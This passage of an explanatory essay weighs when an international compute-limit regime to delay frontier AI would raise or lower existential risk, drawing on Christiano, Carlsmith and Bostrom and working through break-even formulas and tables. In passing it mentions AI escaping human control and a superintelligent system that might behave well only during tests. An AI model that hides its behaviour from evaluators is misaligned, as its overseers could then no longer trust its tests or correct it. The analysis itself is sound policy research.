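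Waiting is less valuable if a government might act too late. Suppose a year of delay is worth one unit of safety research if taken early and 3.5 if taken late, but a government that waits too long gets nothing. Waiting is better only if the government has at least a 28% chance of acting in time. That is less certain than it sounds, given Christiano's estimates of how soon AI could escape control. The government would also need an agreement already in force, because a compute limit takes more than a year to produce a year's delay.

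Christiano would therefore probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security, governance and risk management they need to stop later, when stopping matters most. That is a reasonable use of an early year because these preparations depend on people and institutions as well as research, so a government can't postpone them until AI automates the research. But if a treaty lasts only one year, governments might have to choose between using that year to prepare and saving it for the later stop.

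## When would a compute regime increase the risk?

A compute regime would increase the total risk if its harms outweighed the safety gained during the delay, or if it failed and left the world worse prepared. With the illustrative values used below, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of being enforced exceeds about 31%. If a year of delay removes only half a point of risk, the attempt is not worthwhile even if enforcement is certain. Making the regime stricter would avoid some of the harms but cause others.

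### Careful developers stop and others continue

A limit slows only the developers who obey it. If those are the careful ones, a careless or secret project may be the first to build a dangerous system. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe an "access effect", in which more efficient training lets more developers reach a given level of performance. Leaders normally stay ahead because they gain from the same improvements, but a cap that stops them from advancing lets others catch up.

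Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms may be improving much faster now. METR's findings may imply a 34-fold annual rate for Anthropic. At that rate, the project with a tenth of the compute would need only eight months, though a hidden project with few chips for experiments would struggle to improve its algorithms that quickly. As a historical parallel, Carlsmith cites the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme at many sites for years.

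Carlsmith also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states even if everyone complied. Officials who approve new models have to see how developers build them. If Chinese officials helped review an American safety case, the US government would expect the methods in it to reach Chinese developers, including any secret project. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could move AI work into military programmes, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

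This objection is strongest against rules that bind one country. An agreement between the United States and China would stop the developers most able to take advantage of each other's restraint, and secret projects would have fewer new models to copy. The length of the limit also matters, because at the eight-month halving rate, a violator with a tenth of the leader's compute would have the equivalent of about a sixth after six months. Fist and colleagues doubt that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, and they support only measures that don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

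### Progress after the limit is sudden

Chips that pile up during a limit undo much of the delay, and they can also make the months afterward more dangerous than they would have been without the limit. If the world's chip stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year during a 1.7-year freeze, a developer could then increase its largest training run fivefold in one step. A single model would then bring about seven months of improvement, measured at the pace of progress before the freeze.

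Safety researchers would have had no chance to study the systems in between. If AI agents were already doing most of the research, the extra chips would also let companies run many more of them, so a takeoff could be faster than without the freeze. Bostrom adds an extreme case in which a pause lasts until a dangerous model can run on consumer hardware, by which point no government could control it.

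Nobody has observed the end of a compute limit, so the jump in training compute that would follow can only be estimated. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the jump after a short freeze would be comparable to a normal year's growth. The jump after a five-year freeze would be far larger. Raising the limit gradually would prevent such a jump only if the agreement ended in an orderly way. If it collapsed in a dispute, each side would have a strong reason to use its spare chips at once.

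### Control over chips concentrates power

Whoever decides which chips may train a model also decides who may build advanced AI. Within a country, a regulator can approve a technology without controlling it. For example, America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers compete. Carlsmith thinks this separation between regulating and building is much harder to maintain internationally because there is no neutral third party that rival governments would trust with their secrets.

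Countries could avoid the problem by sharing the secret methods freely, though the leading country would then lose its advantage, or by merging development into a single international project. One country or coalition could also impose the limit on everyone else through military superiority, perhaps with the help of its own AI. Carlsmith considers this concentration of power one of the most serious dangers of restraint. A government that used such power to make itself impossible to remove would cause an existential catastrophe in the sense used here, even if nobody lost control of an AI system.

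The danger grows as the regime extends to more people and smaller machines. Large data centres are few, and inspecting them intrudes little on private life. Governments would have to watch researchers to stop algorithmic progress, and Carlsmith finds that surveillance much more frightening than controls on compute. A limit lasting a year or two can mostly avoid such surveillance, but one lasting decades probably can't.

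However, power could also become concentrated without a regime. Five American companies already own most of the world's AI chips, and the winner of an AI race might gain more power than any inspectorate would have. A delay could give governments time to set up checks on such a winner. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing their decisions and making their powers expire. These safeguards would reduce the danger but also slow decisions, which is a problem for a regime that may have only months to respond to a violation.

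### Enforcement leads to conflict

A regime could cause a conflict over a violation that never happened. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over alleged weapons of mass destruction. International inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and searches after the invasion confirmed that there was none. Evidence about compute would often be more ambiguous, because an undeclared cluster might be a secret training project or a forgotten server room.

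Even a small increase in the chance of war matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime raised the chance of a war between great powers by two percentage points, and that one such war in ten did irreparable damage. The regime would then add 0.2 percentage points to existential risk through war.

Bostrom also warns that campaigning for a pause could intensify the race by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance. By 2026 a campaign would have drawn little further attention, since Washington and Beijing were already restricting chips for strategic reasons. A race without an agreement could also lead to war if one side feared that the other was about to gain a lasting monopoly. A regime's effect on the risk of war therefore depends largely on whether inspections resolve suspicions or create new ones.

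### A temporary limit becomes permanent

A limit may outlast its purpose because the downside of lifting it is immediate and visible, while the downside of keeping it is spread over many years. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Each government could decide not to take the risk that year, and its successor could do the same. Under a strictly enforced global regime, development could not continue anywhere in the meantime.

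Some temporary pauses have led to permanent bans, while others have ended with work resuming. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium affecting its oldest nuclear reactors, soon decided to phase out nuclear power, and closed its last reactors in 2023. Biologists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 resumed them within a few years under new safety rules. They had a narrow set of experiments to assess and could agree on laboratory precautions. Researchers may find it much harder to agree that a superintelligent system is safe, especially if it might behave well only during tests.

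This harm is less likely than it first seems, because algorithmic progress makes a permanent compute limit difficult to maintain. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but doubts that humanity could choose that option. States can reduce the danger further by having the limit expire unless they agree to extend it. In MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, either the United States or China could veto a permanent relaxation of the rules.

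### Other dangers continue and benefits arrive later

Safe superintelligence might prevent pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters, so postponing it leaves humanity exposed to them for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates "state risks", which accumulate for as long as the world remains vulnerable, from "step risks", which come with a particular event such as the creation of superintelligence. Delay reduces the step risk from AI if safety research progresses, but adds to the state risks.

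The paper takes its estimates for other dangers from the philosopher Toby Ord. His estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics add up to about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. By the paper's guess, a year of alignment research removes about one point of AI risk, more than 300 times as much. Including engineered diseases and other new technologies narrows the gap. Carlsmith uses 0.1 points a year for all dangers apart from AI, and at that rate a delay of 0.65 years adds only 0.065 points. The added risk could be much higher if existing AI models made it easier to build biological weapons and defences didn't keep up.

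The lost benefits could be enormous even if the added existential risk is small. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 40 million in 0.65 years. Superintelligence would not save all of them immediately, because new treatments take time to develop and distribute. But anyone who expects it to end most disease and ageing has to count the people who would die because it was delayed.

### Bostrom's model of the best delay

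Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence models this trade-off. His models maximise the expected remaining life of people alive today, and some versions also adjust for quality of life, impatience and risk aversion. None of the models gives weight to people not yet born.

In the simplest version, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. A successful launch raises that to 1,400 years, because medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, while a failed one kills everyone. Launching immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching as long as the chance of failure is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40.

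The more useful version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the initial risk is p₀, the annual death rate is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ afterwards, and the risk falls continuously at rate r, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the model recommends launching at once. Here m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The p₀ in this formula is unrelated to p, the chance of enforcement. Bostrom gives these results, among others:

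| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
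| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions are proportional, so a 10% improvement lowers a 20% risk to 18% in the first year. A higher initial risk justifies a longer delay. The justified delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because very slow progress adds little safety while people die of other causes, and very fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to accept.

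Other assumptions can change the answer by decades. With a 50% initial risk and 1% annual progress, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, it is again best to launch at once.

**A short pause near the end.** Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. As in the alignment roadmap, he expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the system that might be dangerous. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months after a system is ready to deploy, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few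 years before deploying it widely.

In another version, researchers don't know the initial risk and learn about it from repeated tests. They keep working on a system that fails often, as a dangerous one does, and launch earlier after a series of passes. A fixed end date stays the same whatever the tests show, which is a reason for a treaty to state what developers must demonstrate before they may continue.

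An early limit on training compute would mostly add time during the phase when Bostrom thinks extra time is less valuable. It could still help in the way Christiano suggests, by giving companies and governments time to prepare for the later pause.

**How a pause can go wrong.** Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves justify any policy, and that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If a pause came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse a later one when it was needed. Poor regulation could replace useful safety work with paperwork. A failed campaign could discredit the people who gave the warning, or lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers. It could also polarise opinion so much that legislatures could no longer pass careful rules.

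**Objections to the model.** In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about existential risk, objects most strongly to the model's exclusion of future generations. Bostrom, whom Haggstrom counts among his main influences, acknowledges that he left them for later work. In an influential 2003 paper, Bostrom had argued that a utilitarian who values future generations should accept a delay of millions of years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept a large chance of everyone's death in exchange for a very long life, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

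Giving weight to future people lengthens the best delay even without such extreme numbers. Suppose the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, other existential risks run at Carlsmith's 0.1% a year, and safe superintelligence would end them. With a 20% initial risk from AI and 10% annual safety progress, the best delay rises from 8 months to 29 years. That assumes safety research could keep up this pace for three decades, which is doubtful.

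Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high, since only about 0.75% of the world's population currently dies each year. Putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula raises the same 8-month delay to about 11 years. The correct delay would be somewhat shorter than 11 years because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. So even a reader who cares only about people alive today might support a longer delay than the one in the table.

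### The break-even chance of enforcement

The formula introduced with the published comparisons gives the net change in risk from attempting a regime as p(dk − h) − (1 − p)f. Setting it to zero gives the lowest chance of enforcement at which an attempt does no harm on average:

break-even p = f / (dk − h + f)

All the values in this calculation are illustrative. Take d as 0.65 years, the middle of the Longterm Wiki's range for what survives of a one-year slowdown by the major powers. Take k as 2.5 points a year, the middle of the 1 to 4 points in the Longterm Wiki's *AI Acceleration Tradeoff Model*. The harms h and f are both set at 0.5 points, without any measurement behind them. The delay then removes 0.65 × 2.5, or about 1.6 points, and

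break-even p = 0.5 / (1.625 − 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 31%

With an even chance of enforcement, the expected gain is 0.5 × 1.125 − 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.3 points. Changing one value at a time gives a sense of what matters:

| Illustrative change | Break-even chance of enforcement | Expected gain at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0.3 points |
| A year of delay removes 4 points (k = 4) | 19% | 0.8 points |
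| A year of delay removes 1 point (k = 1) | 77% | −0.2 points |
| A year of delay removes half a point (k = 0.5) | None is high enough | −0.3 points |
| Only four months of delay survive (d = 0.33) | 60% | −0.1 points |
| A working regime adds 1 point (h = 1) | 44% | 0.1 points |
| A failed regime adds 1 point (f = 1) | 47% | 0.1 points |

When k is 0.5, the delay lowers the risk by only about 0.3 points, while the working regime adds 0.5. Even perfect enforcement would then raise the risk by nearly 0.2 points, and failure would raise it by 0.5. With these values for d and h, better enforcement can make the attempt worthwhile only if k exceeds about 0.8. A government that doubts whether people would use the time well should resolve that doubt before it invests in inspectors.

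The row with four months of delay matters because late starts, a violator and unused chips can together shorten a planned one-year delay to about that length. An agreement that looks clearly worthwhile in advance can become harmful if nobody plans how it ends.

The calculation also leaves out the value lost by delaying benefits, which the wiki estimates at 0.1 to 0.5% of the future's value per year. In the first row, an even chance of enforcement means an expected delay of about four months, which loses up to 0.16%. Removing 0.3 points of existential risk preserves at least 0.3% of the future's expected value, so the attempt would still be worthwhile by this measure, but by a smaller margin. Someone who shares Bostrom's focus on people alive today would instead have to compare the delay with the results of his model. If the initial risk is 20%, removing 2.5 points in the first year corresponds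 to 12.5% annual progress, for which his formula gives a recommended delay of about two years.

### What happens when a regime is half enforced

The formula treats enforcement as complete success or complete failure. A real regime might inspect most large data centres, miss some hidden chips and have no effect on a few countries outside it. Bostrom points out that strict global enforcement increases the danger of a permanent ban or a totalitarian government, while loose enforcement leaves AI development to the least cooperative states and to secret programmes. The main harms therefore vary in different ways:

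| Harm | Half enforced | Fully enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or secret developers gain ground | Greatest, because only some developers slow down | Small |
| Progress is sudden afterwards | The limit may collapse without warning | States can plan a gradual end |
| Power becomes concentrated | Limited by rivals outside the regime | Greatest |
| Accusations lead to conflict | Greatest, because suspicion is common and proof is scarce | Smaller if inspections are trusted |
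| The limit becomes permanent | Unlikely, because competitors continue | Most likely |
| Other dangers continue | Little added exposure, because the delay is short | Grows with the delay |

A half-enforced regime can therefore be worse than no regime, even if it delays frontier AI a little. Suppose half enforcement cuts the delay to 0.3 years, which removes 0.75 points of risk if k is 2.5. If the regime's own harms stay at 0.5 points, total risk falls by 0.25 points. If those harms rise to 1 point because careless developers take the lead, total risk rises by 0.25 points.

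A duty to declare large training runs holds up well under partial compliance because it requires developers to give up little. If half the states comply, they still learn about each other's projects, and no stock of unused chips builds up. But declarations alone hardly delay anything. A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also holds up under small violations, since a company that exceeds it by a few percentage points gains only a little speed, but it works badly if one large competitor ignores it altogether.

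Of the designs that would stop frontier training, a short mutual suspension is probably the least weakened by imperfect enforcement. In Bostrom's version, the United States and China are equally advanced in AI when dangerous systems are close, and both halt large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. A small hidden project would have little time to catch up, and neither side would need to monitor every researcher or small cluster. If the suspension failed, both sides would have lost months rather than years.

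For longer-lasting limits, Carlsmith recommends reviewing the costs and benefits at each new level of capability, and changing the safety standards if unapproved projects are catching up. This would keep careful developers from waiting while a careless rival overtook them. But it would also give every company a reason to exaggerate its rivals' progress, so the reviewers would need their own evidence. Without this provision, strict standards can backfire, as the monthly risk cap did in Gan's simulation.

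A long ban with a low compute threshold deteriorates the most over time. A violator needs only a few hundred chips to break it, each improvement in training methods makes those chips more useful, and the states that comply fall further behind every year. A hardwired pause would hold up somewhat better, because violators could not easily replace or add to their old training chips. It would still give an advantage to any state that had hidden a large stock of chips before the count began.
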